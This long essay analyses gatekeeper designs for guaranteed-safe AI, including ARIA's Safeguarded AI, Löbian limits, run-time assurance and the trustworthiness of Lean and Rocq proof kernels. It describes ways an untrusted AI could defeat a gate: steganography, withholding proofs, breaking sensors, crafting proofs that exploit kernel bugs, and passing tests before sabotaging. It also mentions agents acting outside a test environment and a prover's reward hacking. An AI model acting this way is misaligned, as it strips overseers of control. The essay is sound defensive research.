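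One of his example specifications limits the probability that the controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. This resembles the target theorem in the suggester-verifier architecture, with doing nothing as the fallback. The thesis also allows weaker certificates, which are records of a randomised calculation whose answer becomes correct as the computation grows. Checking such a record confirms that the calculation ran as claimed, but the answer so far may be wrong. The argument from the soundness of T therefore applies to the programme's proofs but not to these weaker certificates.

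By November 2025, ARIA had stopped the competition for an £18 million award to develop the machine learning. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple explained that leading models had improved faster than he expected and that many of the capabilities the programme needed would probably arrive without its help. He also suggested that AI companies could use the programme's tools in training. A proof must hold in all cases, so an AI that has to produce one can less easily get a good score by cheating than an AI that only has to pass a set of tests.

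ARIA (2026) reported at the end of April that Dalrymple had handed the programme to Nora Ammann after almost three years. In *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the thesis (May 2026), Ammann judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme has moved the £18 million to tools for formal verification and now aims to make society more resilient to AI, starting with cybersecurity. On the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA also announced that it would not go ahead with a second phase of applications to physical systems, because progress in AI had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

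One of the planned tools is a database that can require a proof for each new entry. Ammann writes that any theorem in it would be "guaranteed true (modulo the proof checker and its axioms)". Trust in the checker and its axioms is the belief that the builders hold outside T. ARIA is also offering to pay teams to write security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. A separate team will then attack the software. ARIA's page, *Safeguarded AI*, does not yet name the winners of the first call. A funding notice, Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, gives 31 October 2026 as the deadline for the latest round.

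The programme, which has £59 million and ends in 2027, is therefore still working on proof checking and the languages around it. But it has cancelled both the work meant to train a leading AI model for use behind the gate and the planned next round of physical applications. Ammann hopes to return to physical systems as the tools mature. The complete gatekeeper is still a proposal, and the case for it rests more on argument than on experience.

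### What the checking costs

A gate rejects some safe proposals. Suppose the AI proposes to keep the drain shut for fifteen minutes instead of ten. At 5 litres a minute the tank could reach 115 litres, so the AI cannot prove that the tank won't overflow, and the gate blocks the proposal. If only 2 litres a minute are actually coming in, the tank would reach only 70 litres, and the gate has blocked a safe proposal because the world model allowed for more inflow than there was. In a more complex system, the gate will also reject safe proposals because nobody has found the proof.

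Ammann concedes that a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be out of reach. She hopes that AI can find indirect certificates instead, such as Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function assigns a number to every state of a system, and the number falls as the system runs, much as a pendulum's energy falls because of friction. Such a function can be very hard to find and much easier to check. Ammann also acknowledges that how much AI can help depends on how reliable and aligned it is. An AI could make the gate useless by withholding its proofs, although it could not get a dangerous action through that way.

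Checking also takes time. Verifying a controller once, for every situation in the world model, avoids a delay before each action, but the number of situations can grow exponentially. For systems where this happens, Dalrymple suggests a verifier fast enough to run while the controller is operating.

The most serious drawback is that the guarantee depends on the specification and the world model. If a burst pipe adds 8 litres a minute while the drain is shut, the tank will go from 40 litres to 120 in ten minutes and overflow despite a valid proof. Andrew Dickson, one of the main critics of guaranteed-safe AI, objects that its proofs will only ever be about "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. He gives the example of the Mars lander Perseverance, whose engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but none that the lander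 would reach the ground safely.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the 2024 paper, replies to Dickson and others. It accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but argues that the model has to be cautious rather than exact. For example, "the temperature will stay below 50 degrees" can be true even if nobody knows what the temperature will be. It also argues that every other approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are at least written down. This is a good answer to the complaint that models are simplified, but it helps less when the model leaves out the burst pipe. For that case, the reply relies on monitors that detect the unexpected data and switch to a more conservative policy.

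Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this risk. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe for *n* steps, then we should believe it is safe in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is one in 10,000, this bound is about 99% for a hundred steps but only 37% for ten thousand, so small risks add up over many steps in the world as they do over many rewrites.

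Dalrymple and his colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down safely. The time limit alone does not stop risk from accumulating, but it lets people correct the world model between periods. Dickson doubts that guarantees over short periods would be very useful. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers with a design called the black-box simplex architecture, in which a capable controller may do anything from which a simpler baseline controller can still recover. The verifier then has to check only a few steps ahead. The tank works this way, with a proof that covers ten minutes and a fallback policy that handles the time after that.

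The value of ε may also depend on the proposer. If the world model contains one obscure error, a randomly chosen proposal will rarely depend on it, but a capable AI that wants something the specification forbids may search for proposals that do. Some critics worry that an AI could smuggle dangerous effects past the gate, for example through steganography (hiding messages in innocent-looking material). A sound check will stop any effect that the specification forbids, however well the AI hides it, but only if the world model includes that effect.

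The people who write the model therefore still have to consider what an agent smarter than themselves might do, which is an informal version of the problem the gate was meant to avoid. This is manageable if the AI's outputs are limited. The modellers can work out the effect of every position of a drain without predicting which one the AI will choose. It is much harder if the output is advice. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a specification forbidding a chatbot to give harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice is harmful depends on many different facts.

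### A fixed meta level

Whether these limits matter depends on what people want the AI to do. One participant in an online discussion of tiling research argued that the Löbian obstacle is important for an AI that will improve itself until it is superintelligent, but makes the research considerably harder. This participant preferred to keep a "meta level" of the system fixed and let everything below it become very capable. Such a system might be enough for a limited but decisive task, and its designers might more easily show that it will behave well.

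The meta level in this argument is the AI's learning algorithm. A researcher who works on tiling replied that if we don't understand what the algorithm has learned, we can't rule out that the system contains agents with their own views about self-improvement. This is a strong objection to relying on a fixed learning algorithm, because knowing that the algorithm is fixed gives us little information about what it produces. The objection is weaker against a gate, which also keeps a meta level fixed but checks the output, so any agents inside the AI would still have to get their proposals past the checker.

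The same researcher no longer pursues the Löbian approach to tiling, and thinks it is better to prove safety properties of a whole system than to prove that each of its actions is safe. This view counts against a gate that checks actions one by one. It counts less against the formal definition of guaranteed-safe AI, under which the verifier can bound the probability that an entire policy causes harm.

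A fixed meta level seems to be enough for limited aims. Dalrymple and colleagues propose DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and computers that nobody can log into without the correct credentials. People can write the specifications for such devices themselves, and they can switch a device off while they change its checker. The AI does not have to approve a successor or justify its own logic in either case.

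But even a narrow system may need a gate that changes. The applications in Dalrymple's thesis include balancing supply and demand on an electricity grid and keeping models of the grid up to date as households install solar panels. A proof about last year's grid may not apply to this year's, so someone has to revise the world model while the AI is still in use.

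## Plans whose safety depends on later decisions

The Löbian obstacle can arise even if the gate never changes, because the first step of many useful plans is safe only if the AI makes good decisions later. A proof that the first step is safe must also cover those decisions.

### A repair that takes ten hours

Suppose a tank contains 60 cubic metres of water and must never contain more than 100. Up to 5 cubic metres flow in every hour. An open drain normally keeps the level from rising, but it needs a ten-hour repair, and the AI asks to close it. With the drain closed, the tank could reach 60 + 10 × 5 = 110 cubic metres. A pump can remove up to 2 cubic metres an hour, but it is expensive to run and the inflow is often low. The AI therefore proposes to wait five hours before deciding how much to pump.

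By then the tank will contain at most 85 cubic metres. The AI will submit a pumping plan for the other five hours, and the gate will approve the plan only if it comes with a proof in T that the tank stays within its limit. So the AI argues that closing the drain now is safe, since any plan the gate approves later will be safe.

Let φ(*a*) be the statement "under pumping plan *a*, the tank never contains more than 100 cubic metres, whatever the inflow". To turn the AI's argument into a proof, we need

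T ⊢ for every plan *a*, □φ(*a*) → φ(*a*).

This is the reflection schema for φ, which the self-modifying agent needed to trust its successor. By Löb's theorem, if T proves this, it also proves φ(*a*) for every plan, including the plan to leave the pump off. But T also proves that with the pump off the tank may reach 85 + 5 × 5 = 110 cubic metres, so T would be inconsistent. If T is consistent, the AI therefore cannot prove its proposal safe in this way. The problem arises here without any upgrade, because the "successor" that the AI has to trust is the same gate five hours later.

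The argument's second gap is that a gate can block bad plans but can't make the AI submit a good one. If no valid plan arrives after five hours, the fallback policy takes over, but the usual fallback, opening the drain, is impossible during the repair.

The AI can avoid both problems by submitting a fixed schedule along with its request. Suppose a timer runs the pump at 2 cubic metres an hour for the whole repair. The tank then reaches at most 60 + 10 × (5 − 2) = 90 cubic metres. This proof involves only the water, the pump and the timer, so it doesn't depend on any later decision. The schedule can also respond to events. Suppose that, instead of the timer, a switch starts the pump when the tank reaches 70 cubic metres and keeps it running. The level then reaches at most 94 cubic metres, and the pump may never have to start if little water comes in.

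The later check could also be made simpler. The gate could add up the inflow and outflow under the submitted plan instead of accepting any proof in T. T can prove that this calculation is correct, as it can for a sorting routine, so it can prove that every plan that passes the check is safe. This closes the first gap, but only for specifications simple enough to check by a known calculation. The AI might still fail to submit a plan.

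### Always leaving a way back

A more general remedy is to require that every action leave the system in a state from which the fallback policy can keep it safe. Call such a state *recoverable*. More exactly, a state is recoverable if the fallback policy, starting there, would satisfy the safety specification from then on, in every way the world model allows. The gate accepts an action only if it comes with a proof in T of two claims:

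1. The system satisfies the specification for as long as the action lasts.
2. Every state in which the action can end is recoverable.

If the gate has accepted nothing when it is time to act, the fallback policy acts instead.

During the repair, the fallback policy could be to run the pump at full power until the drain reopens. If the tank contains *L* cubic metres and the repair has *h* hours left, the level can rise by at most 3*h*, so the state is recoverable if *L* + 3*h* ≤ 100. When the repair starts, this sum is 60 + 30 = 90. After five hours without pumping, it is at most 85 + 15 = 100. The gate can therefore let the AI close the drain and wait five hours, as it originally planned. The AI now has to prove only that the pump will still be able to prevent an overflow after those five hours, and no longer has to prove that its later decisions will be safe.

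The builders can prove by induction that every run of this system is safe, assuming that T is sound, the world model is correct and the system starts in a recoverable state. For the induction, they consider any step that begins in a recoverable state.

- If the gate accepts an action, T proves both claims about it. Since T is sound, the claims are true, so the step is safe and ends in a recoverable state.
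- If the gate accepts nothing, the fallback policy acts. The step is safe by the definition of a recoverable state. The next state is also recoverable, because the fallback policy can simply continue.

Either way, the next step also begins in a recoverable state, so every step is safe. The whole argument takes place outside T, and the AI's proofs don't have to include any claims about what the gate will approve later.

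For this to work, the fallback policy must not depend on the gate's later approvals. Fallenstein and Soares describe what goes wrong otherwise in the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. Its fallback is to stay as it is and keep checking proofs. If its theory were inconsistent, its later checks could approve any policy, including, by luck, the best one. The machine cannot prove that its theory is consistent, so it cannot rule this out, and therefore cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is.

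### Run-time assurance

Control engineers have followed the same rule for decades and call it *run-time assurance*. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a filter between a machine and its unverified *primary controller*, which may be a person, a conventional program or a neural network. The filter normally passes on the primary controller's commands, but changes or replaces any that would make the system unsafe.

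Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states that satisfy the safety constraint now from states in which the system can continue to satisfy it. A car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time. For the tank, the constraint is *L* ≤ 100, but a filter that checked only this would intervene too late. The tank can continue to satisfy the constraint only if *L* + 3*h* ≤ 100.

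Versions of this idea have different names in different fields. In the *Simplex architecture*, a monitor switches from the primary controller to a backup before recovery becomes impossible. In reinforcement learning, where an AI learns by trial and error, a filter that blocks unsafe actions during training is called a *shield*. In *model-predictive control*, the controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. If every plan must end in a set of states where the system can safely remain, the rest of the old plan is always available as a new one, so the controller never runs out of acceptable plans. This property is called *recursive feasibility*.

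In the original Simplex architecture, engineers must prove in advance that the backup controller is safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) remove this requirement in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. With each new command, an untrusted backup controller submits a sequence of further commands meant to keep the system safe indefinitely. A trusted decision module checks the whole sequence against a model of the system. If the sequence passes, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If it fails, or if the check takes too long, the module continues with the last sequence it stored. The fixed pumping schedule for the tank is a sequence of this kind.

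Mehmood and colleagues prove by induction that the system stays safe whatever the two untrusted controllers do, provided the decision module is correct and starts with a safe sequence. They point out that safety alone is easy to achieve, because a module that rejects every new sequence also meets their definition of correctness. Their second theorem therefore gives conditions under which the module never overrides the primary controller.

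They also tested the design in simulations in which F-16 fighter jets start on the edge of a circle and fly towards its centre. Neural networks designed for encounters between two aircraft supplied the backup plans. When these networks steered three jets without the decision module, two of the jets came within 175 feet of each other. With the module, which required a separation of 1,500 feet, the closest distance was 1,602 feet. In a test with fifteen jets, two collided without the module, but with it all fifteen crossed the circle safely and came no closer than 1,500.5 feet to each other. These results illustrate the theorem well, but the module predicted the jets' movements with the same kind of model that the simulation used, so the results are not evidence that such a model would be accurate enough for real aircraft.

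The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which has been used on F-16s, repeatedly predicts the path the jet would take if it rolled its wings level and pulled up. If that path would come too close to the terrain, the system carries out the manoeuvre. The pilot can fly freely as long as this manoeuvre would still save the aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 case in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before Auto GCAS pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

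*Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that 75% of F-16 pilot deaths come from flying a working aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin's undated web page *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. An older count from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) is 11 pilots and 10 aircraft. Both organisations helped to develop the system, and their counts leave out any crashes it failed to prevent. Still, the record is good evidence that a simple fallback can protect a complex system whose controller has failed. It is much weaker evidence that a fallback would work against an AI that looks for gaps in it, because F-16 pilots don't want to crash.

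### Plans that the rule forbids

The rule's drawback is that the gate rejects plans that would work only if the AI is competent later. Suppose that after five hours without pumping, the AI wants to wait one more hour because it expects to persuade the waterworks to divert the inflow. The tank could contain 90 cubic metres by then, and over the remaining four hours it could reach 102 even with the pump at full power. The gate rejects the proposal, although the AI may be right about the waterworks. For the same reason, a gate whose only fallback is to hold still would never let a robot surgeon make the first cut.

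The actions the AI may take therefore depend on how much its fallback policy can handle. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this limit in the Simplex architecture for mobile robots. They give the unverified controller more room to operate by adding several backup controllers and letting the system switch safely between them. They report that the system stayed safe even when they deliberately introduced faults. Stopping would be fatal for a fixed-wing aircraft, but a fallback can use other safe behaviors. Hobbs and colleagues mention circling for aircraft and safe orbits for spacecraft.

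The AI can also design a fallback for each proposal, as in the black-box version of Simplex. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) describes a similar arrangement, in which the unverified controller may leave the region where the backup is known to work if it first demonstrates that doing so is safe. Designing its own fallbacks lets the AI use all its current skill, provided it can write its contingency plans as a fixed program and prove that they work. But it cannot count on later solving a problem it doesn't yet know how to solve, which many ambitious projects require.

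The builders could allow such projects by estimating how competent the AI will be and accepting a bound on the probability of harm. If the AI found a good pumping plan in 999 of 1,000 tests, they might put a failure rate of about one in a thousand into the world model. This could be reasonable for a system whose behaviour is stable and well understood. However, the safety argument would then depend on the AI behaving in future as it did in the tests, an assumption the gate was meant to avoid. An AI with the goal of making the tank overflow could pass every test and then submit no plan when one was needed.

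Engineers use run-time assurance partly because they can't verify the AI itself. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a Simplex-style layer on top of testing and verification, because complete verification of realistic systems with learned components is still infeasible. For such systems, losing some ambitious plans may be acceptable.

### The gate as a physical object

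The induction also assumes that the gate and the fallback policy still work at every step. But the gate is a computer that needs electricity, dry surroundings, accurate sensors and a connection to the pump. Suppose the pump empties into a channel next to the control room. The AI could correctly prove that its schedule keeps the tank below 90 cubic metres, even though the pumped water floods the room and destroys the computer. If this happens at the end of the tenth hour, the schedule still meets a specification that covers only the water level during the repair, but nothing is left to check the AI's proposals at the next step.

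The specification must therefore protect the gate as well as the tank. Each action must end in a state that is recoverable and in which the gate is intact. "Intact" means that the checker's program, the logic, the specification and the world model are unaltered, and that the sensors, the computer and the controls still work. The fallback policy must also keep the gate intact, and the world model must describe how the AI's actions could affect the gate. Each step then preserves both conditions, so the induction works as before.

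Proving that the gate will remain intact means proving that a certain computer will still be running a certain program tomorrow, which is a claim about hardware and software. The proof doesn't have to show in T that whatever this program accepts is true, so it still doesn't need the reflection schema.

Some failures will happen anyway, so the builders also have to decide what the system does when part of the gate breaks. Auto GCAS must not start its manoeuvre if a subsystem it relies on has failed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a faulty navigation system, which could make Auto GCAS roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. When a subsystem fails, the pilot keeps control, which makes sense because people trust the pilot. A gate built the same way would hand control to an untrusted AI whenever a sensor broke, and the AI might then have a reason to break one. A broken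 gate should trigger the fallback policy instead. For example, the pump could be wired to run at full power unless the gate keeps signalling it to stop.

Hobbs and colleagues suggest detecting failures by monitoring for missing "heartbeat" signals from components and for sensor readings outside a reasonable range. Dalrymple and colleagues describe sensors that erase their cryptographic keys when tampered with, so they can no longer sign their readings. These measures help, but Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that run-time assurance adds components that can fail and gives attackers more targets.

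This is a practical concern, since AI agents have already affected systems that their testers meant to keep out of reach. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents had acted on systems outside their test environment during a test that July.

Here too, modelling is manageable if the AI can only set the speed of a pump. If it can run programs on a network that also connects to the gate, the world model has to cover the network's software, the other machines on it and the people who maintain them, and a single omission could invalidate the guarantee. Physically disconnecting the gate from that network would make the model much simpler.

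Requiring the checker's program to stay unaltered also rules out improvements. If the AI finds a bug in the checker and proposes a correction, the gate has to reject it, however good it is. People can still make the change themselves while the fallback policy is in control, but they need their own reasons to trust the new checker.

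## How proof-assistant communities come to trust their kernels

The safety arguments for a gate assume that its proof checker accepts only valid proofs. Most experience with such checkers comes from *proof assistants* such as Lean, HOL Light and Rocq (named Coq until 2025), which help people write formal proofs and then check every step. The kernel does the checking, and a *soundness bug* is a mistake in the kernel that lets someone prove a false statement. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), which describes a large collaboration in Lean, calls such bugs "rare but not entirely non-existent". A single soundness bug can make a kernel worthless, because any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

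### Keeping the trusted part small

Most of a proof assistant's code is outside its kernel. Much of that code consists of *tactics*, small programs that search for proofs or fill in routine steps, and nobody expects all of them to be free of bugs. Developers rely on two old ideas to stop a faulty tactic from producing a false theorem.

Robin Milner and his colleagues introduced the design that HOL Light uses in the 1970s, in a system called LCF (Logic for Computable Functions). In this design, theorems are a data type that only a few kernel functions can create. One of these functions takes the theorems "if A, then B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". A tactic, which is a program that automates proof steps, may contain any code, but it can obtain a theorem only by calling the kernel's functions. A faulty tactic will therefore either fail or prove a true statement other than the intended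 one.

The other idea comes from Automath, a language that the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn began developing in the late 1960s. A proof in Automath is a complete text that a simple program can check. A proof assistant satisfies the *de Bruijn criterion* if it produces proofs that a small, independent program can check. Lean and Rocq construct complete proofs, so anyone who distrusts the official kernel can write another one and run it on the same proofs.

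The difference between the two designs matters most when the author of a proof may be hostile. An LCF proof is a program that runs next to the kernel, so its safety depends on the programming language. HOL Light is written in OCaml, and in older versions of OCaml a program could change the characters of an existing string. A hostile author could have written a tactic that renamed a constant inside a theorem the kernel had already created. A stored proof is only data and cannot do this, although the program that reads it may still have bugs.

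In Lean, people usually write a script that generates the complete proof, and the script can run arbitrary code. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, an online essay by two specialists, Max and Thomas, describes what a hostile script could do. It could redefine the command that declares a theorem, so that the text on the screen means something else, or it could alter the copy of Lean installed on the computer. People can check untrusted Lean proofs with a tool called *comparator*, which runs the script in isolation, exports the finished proof as plain data and checks that data. It also compares the theorem with a trusted statement the users wrote themselves. Rute (2025) had proposed this arrangement on Lean's discussion forum.

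### How small the kernels are

Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof, citing Norman Megill, who created Metamath, a proof language designed to be easy to check. The estimate is right for Metamath, for which Raph Levien wrote a verifier in about 350 lines of Python. The verifier does almost nothing except substitute expressions for the variables of an earlier theorem and confirm that the result matches, symbol by symbol. It reads even the rules of logic from its input file. HOL Light's kernel is about the same size, at roughly 400 lines of OCaml.

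The estimate is wrong for the proof assistants that are now most popular with AI companies. Lean's kernel has several thousand lines of C++, and Rocq's has tens of thousands of lines, mostly OCaml. These kernels are larger because they do more. For example, they can check that 200 × 300 = 60,000 by doing the multiplication instead of reading a proof that spells out every step. They also have to check definitions of new data types and make sure that recursive functions terminate. In *Coq trusted kernel code size*, a Coq developer also counts parts of two supporting libraries as trusted code. The developer calls the module system, which lets people package and reuse groups of definitions, "fuzzy", and calls another feature, template polymorphism, "outright broken".

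Metamath's short verifier also relies on other software. Definitions in Metamath's main library are technically extra axioms, and the basic verifier does not check that they are harmless, so the community uses a separate program for that. The verifier's line count also excludes the Python interpreter, which has hundreds of thousands of lines.

The builders of a gate could choose a 400-line kernel, but they would then need proofs written for it. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes OpenAI's collection of 719 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. According to *ProofStudio* (2026), Anthropic and a company called Theorem used Claude to prove in Rocq that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries do not crash, under stated assumptions. A program could translate such proofs for a smaller kernel. The kernel would check the translated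 proofs, but people would have to confirm that the program had translated the theorems correctly. The translated proofs might also be very long.

### Rocq's list of critical bugs

The developers of Rocq, formerly called Coq, keep a public list of critical bugs in *critical-bugs.md*. As of version 8.20, released in 2024, the list contains 49 fixed bugs, six unfixed ones and one that probably could not have been exploited. It goes back to version 8.0, released in 2004, so the developers recorded two to three bugs a year on average.

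Nineteen of the 49 fixed bugs are in the code that evaluates expressions and decides whether two of them compute to the same result. The kernel has three versions of this code, two of them written for speed. One of the fast versions numbered the cases of a data type with a single byte, so it confused cases when a type had more than 256. The other could translate two different names into the same OCaml name, which was enough to make "true" and "false" equal. The separate checker coqchk leaves out both fast versions, and 16 of the 19 bugs never affected it. This is good evidence that a simpler second checker is worth having.

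A second checker has also caught a bug. When the developer Enrico Tassi ran coqchk on a large mathematical library, he found that Coq was failing to store certain constraints between files. But coqchk shares code and ideas with the kernel, so it has some of the same faults. A flaw in template polymorphism dates from May 2006, and developers fixed its general form only in August 2019. When they tried the exploit on two versions of coqchk, both accepted it.

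Most of the people who found the bugs on the list work on Coq. Several found a bug while investigating another bug report or an unexpected failure. None of the entries mentions a published theorem that was false because of a bug, and no such case seems to be known for Lean or HOL Light either. This is reassuring, although a false theorem might go unnoticed if nobody had a reason to doubt it.

The developers also rate how likely each bug is to cause trouble, and they usually conclude that nobody would trigger it by chance. For ordinary users, accidental triggering is the right risk to assess. People who rely on CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof in Coq, can safely assume that its authors did not search the kernel for weaknesses and design their code around one. The builders of a gate cannot assume this about an untrusted AI. They get little reassurance from learning that a bug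 "requires a specially constructed file", because the AI constructs the files and could design one to trigger the bug.

### The summer of 2026

Lean 3, the previous version of Lean, had no reported soundness bugs in its kernel in its whole release history. In less than eight weeks of 2026, the developers of Lean 4 released fixes for at least four, and people had found all four with the help of AI.

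The first fix came on 22 July. Lean (2026) credits Patrick Hulin, who used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding the bug. A script could exploit it only by running in the same process as the kernel, where it already had cruder ways to cheat, so people who used comparator were safe.

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The conjecture says that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number *n* with 3*n* + 1 always leads to 1. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* explains that Kumar's proof had no gaps that Lean would flag, and that the kernel accepted it. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of a contradiction on 28 July and reported the bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later.

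The mistake concerned data types that contain other data types. A type can have a parameter that does not appear in any of its contents. When the kernel converted certain definitions into a simpler form, it dropped any such parameter before checking it, so a malformed expression there could go undetected in a proof. Lean (2026) confirms in the notes for the corrected version that comparator gave no protection this time, because the malformed definition survived the export.

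Kumar's proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did check the parameter, but it had an unrelated bug in how it checked another kind of expression, and the hidden expression exploited that bug. A user with current versions of both kernels would have been protected at every stage, because Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug and Bailey's project had fixed it before anyone reported the Lean one. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI had seen Chen's report.

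On 14 September, Lean (2026) announced fixes for three more ways to prove a contradiction, two of which were in the kernel. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three after using the company's internal models.

- To save time, the kernel remembered which expressions it had found equal. If it had confirmed that A equals B and that B equals C, it also treated A and C as equal, even where its direct test would have failed to confirm this. Its answers therefore depended on the order of earlier comparisons. An OpenAI agent constructed two different exploits, both of which nanoda caught.
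- When the kernel could not work out whether an expression was a proposition, it assumed that it was not, and skipped a safety check that applies to propositions. Nanoda made the same mistake.

The third was in the software that runs the kernel. All three need a deliberately constructed input, so they matter to people who receive proofs from untrusted sources, but not to people who only write their own.

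Rocq's developers also had to deal with new soundness bugs. In August, Red Hat (2026) recorded one in the check that recursive functions terminate. Without this check, someone could define a number as one more than itself, which leads to a contradiction. When several functions called each other, the check looked only at functions that called themselves, so it could accept a definition that never terminates. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72714 rocq* (2026) shows that another Rocq bug has a number in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities, although soundness bugs used to interest mainly logicians.

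Lean's developers have since added checks that should catch whole classes of malformed definitions. For example, the kernel now examines the rules it generates for each data type as well as the user's definition. The developers also promised to invest in more independent kernels. These measures are sensible, but several fixes in one summer suggest that Lean 3's clean record was partly due to how few people were looking for flaws.

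### Can a gate rely on such a kernel?

*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) takes these events as proof that automated checking is a dead end. It argues that relying on a kernel only moves the problem into complex software that AI can exploit, and that the volume of machine-written proofs will leave most flaws undetected. The first point is fair, but the record does not fully support the second. People exposed the Collatz proof within days, and the same AI models that find bugs also help developers fix them.

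Kang and Kim prove that when an AI proposes candidates and a verifier checks them, a "yes" from the system is correct however the AI found its candidate. But the theorem treats the check as an exact mathematical relation, while a gate runs a program that is supposed to compute that relation. If the program has a bug, a better proposer can find an invalid proof that the program accepts.

AI systems may also learn to do this in training without anyone asking them to. Developers often train proof-writing models by rewarding proofs that Lean accepts. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) found that at least three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained this way, relied on a bug in Lean's user interface. The bug made one tactic report success even though the kernel had not checked an ordinary proof of the theorem. A stricter test would have rejected all three. Training will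 reward an exploit as much as a valid proof if the checker accepts both, though these three proofs are not evidence that the model intended to cheat.

Max has bet Thomas $256 that within a year, an AI-written Lean proof will pass comparator and attract the attention of experts, who will need at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed. Thomas, who reviews Lean code professionally, also expects more soundness bugs but thinks experts would expose such a proof faster. They can inspect the exported proof in many ways, and at least one usually reveals something odd about an exploit that the kernel accepts. For example, writing out the malformed definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary source code and reading it back in produces an error.

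Thomas's case is persuasive for mathematics, where a surprising result gets days of scrutiny before anyone depends on it. A gate that carries out a proposal as soon as the kernel accepts it leaves no time for that scrutiny. Its builders could add a delay for actions that can wait and require several kernels to accept the rest.

More kernels help only if their bugs differ. If two kernels each have a 1% chance of containing an exploitable bug, and the bugs are independent, the chance that both kernels have one is one in 10,000. The events of 2026 show that this figure is too optimistic. One of the OpenAI bugs was in both the official kernel and nanoda, which suggests that the writers of different kernels can make the same mistake. The Collatz proof combined two separate bugs, so even different mistakes may not be enough if an attacker can find both. Metamath's community has an advantage because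 its language is so simple that volunteers have written many verifiers, and they run several of them on every change to the main library.

### What a kernel can prove about itself

Since a proof assistant can reason about programs, people have used proof assistants to verify their own kernels. For a kernel that checks proofs in a theory T, they might want to prove either of two claims:

- The kernel accepts a theorem only if it follows from the axioms and rules of T.
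- The kernel never accepts a contradiction.

A theory T can prove that a correct kernel follows its rules. But if the kernel accepts every valid proof in T, it avoids contradictions only if T is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency. So a project that verifies such a kernel in T has to add an assumption that T cannot prove, or stop at showing that the kernel follows the rules.

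John Harrison, who wrote HOL Light, dealt with this in two ways in *Towards Self-Verification of HOL Light* (2006). HOL, the logic of HOL Light, has an axiom of infinity, which says that an infinite collection exists. Harrison first used HOL to prove that HOL without this axiom is consistent. The weaker logic needs only finite collections of every size, and the axiom of infinity lets HOL gather all of these into one model. Everything the weaker logic proves is true in that model, so it cannot prove a contradiction.

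Harrison then proved that full HOL is consistent, but he had to add an axiom. The axiom provides a collection that is larger than the natural numbers and larger than the collection of all subsets of any smaller collection. This is large enough to build a model of HOL. The extended logic cannot prove its own consistency either, because Gödel's theorem also applies to it. The extra strength came from the axiom of infinity in the first proof and from the new axiom in the second.

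The MetaRocq project (formerly MetaCoq) has written a type checker for most of Rocq's core language and verified it in Rocq. The Coq developer quoted above says the project was started so that people who agree on the specification can know that the implementation is correct. Its central assumption is *normalization*, the property that every well-formed expression reaches a final value after finitely many steps of computation. A proof of a contradiction in Rocq would be such an expression, and its final value would have to be a direct proof of the contradiction, but no such direct proof exists. Normalization therefore implies that the logic is consistent, so Rocq cannot prove it and MetaRocq takes it as an axiom. The project also assumes, without proof, that the check on recursive functions is correct, and the bug that Red Hat recorded in August was in this check.

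Lean4Lean, by Mario Carneiro and others, is a Lean kernel written in Lean. A correctness proof, also in Lean and still under way, is meant to show that the kernel accepts only what Lean's rules allow. The proof does not require assuming that those rules are consistent, but anyone who wants to conclude that Lean4Lean will never accept a contradiction has to add that assumption, or an axiom strong enough to imply it.

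Lean4Lean was vulnerable to the Collatz bug too, because its developers had copied the official kernel's treatment of data types. According to Max and Thomas, nested data types are among the last parts they have left to formalise, so the bug was in a part the proof did not cover. Nobody has verified the other kernels, so in principle they offer less assurance, but a partial proof protects only the part it covers.

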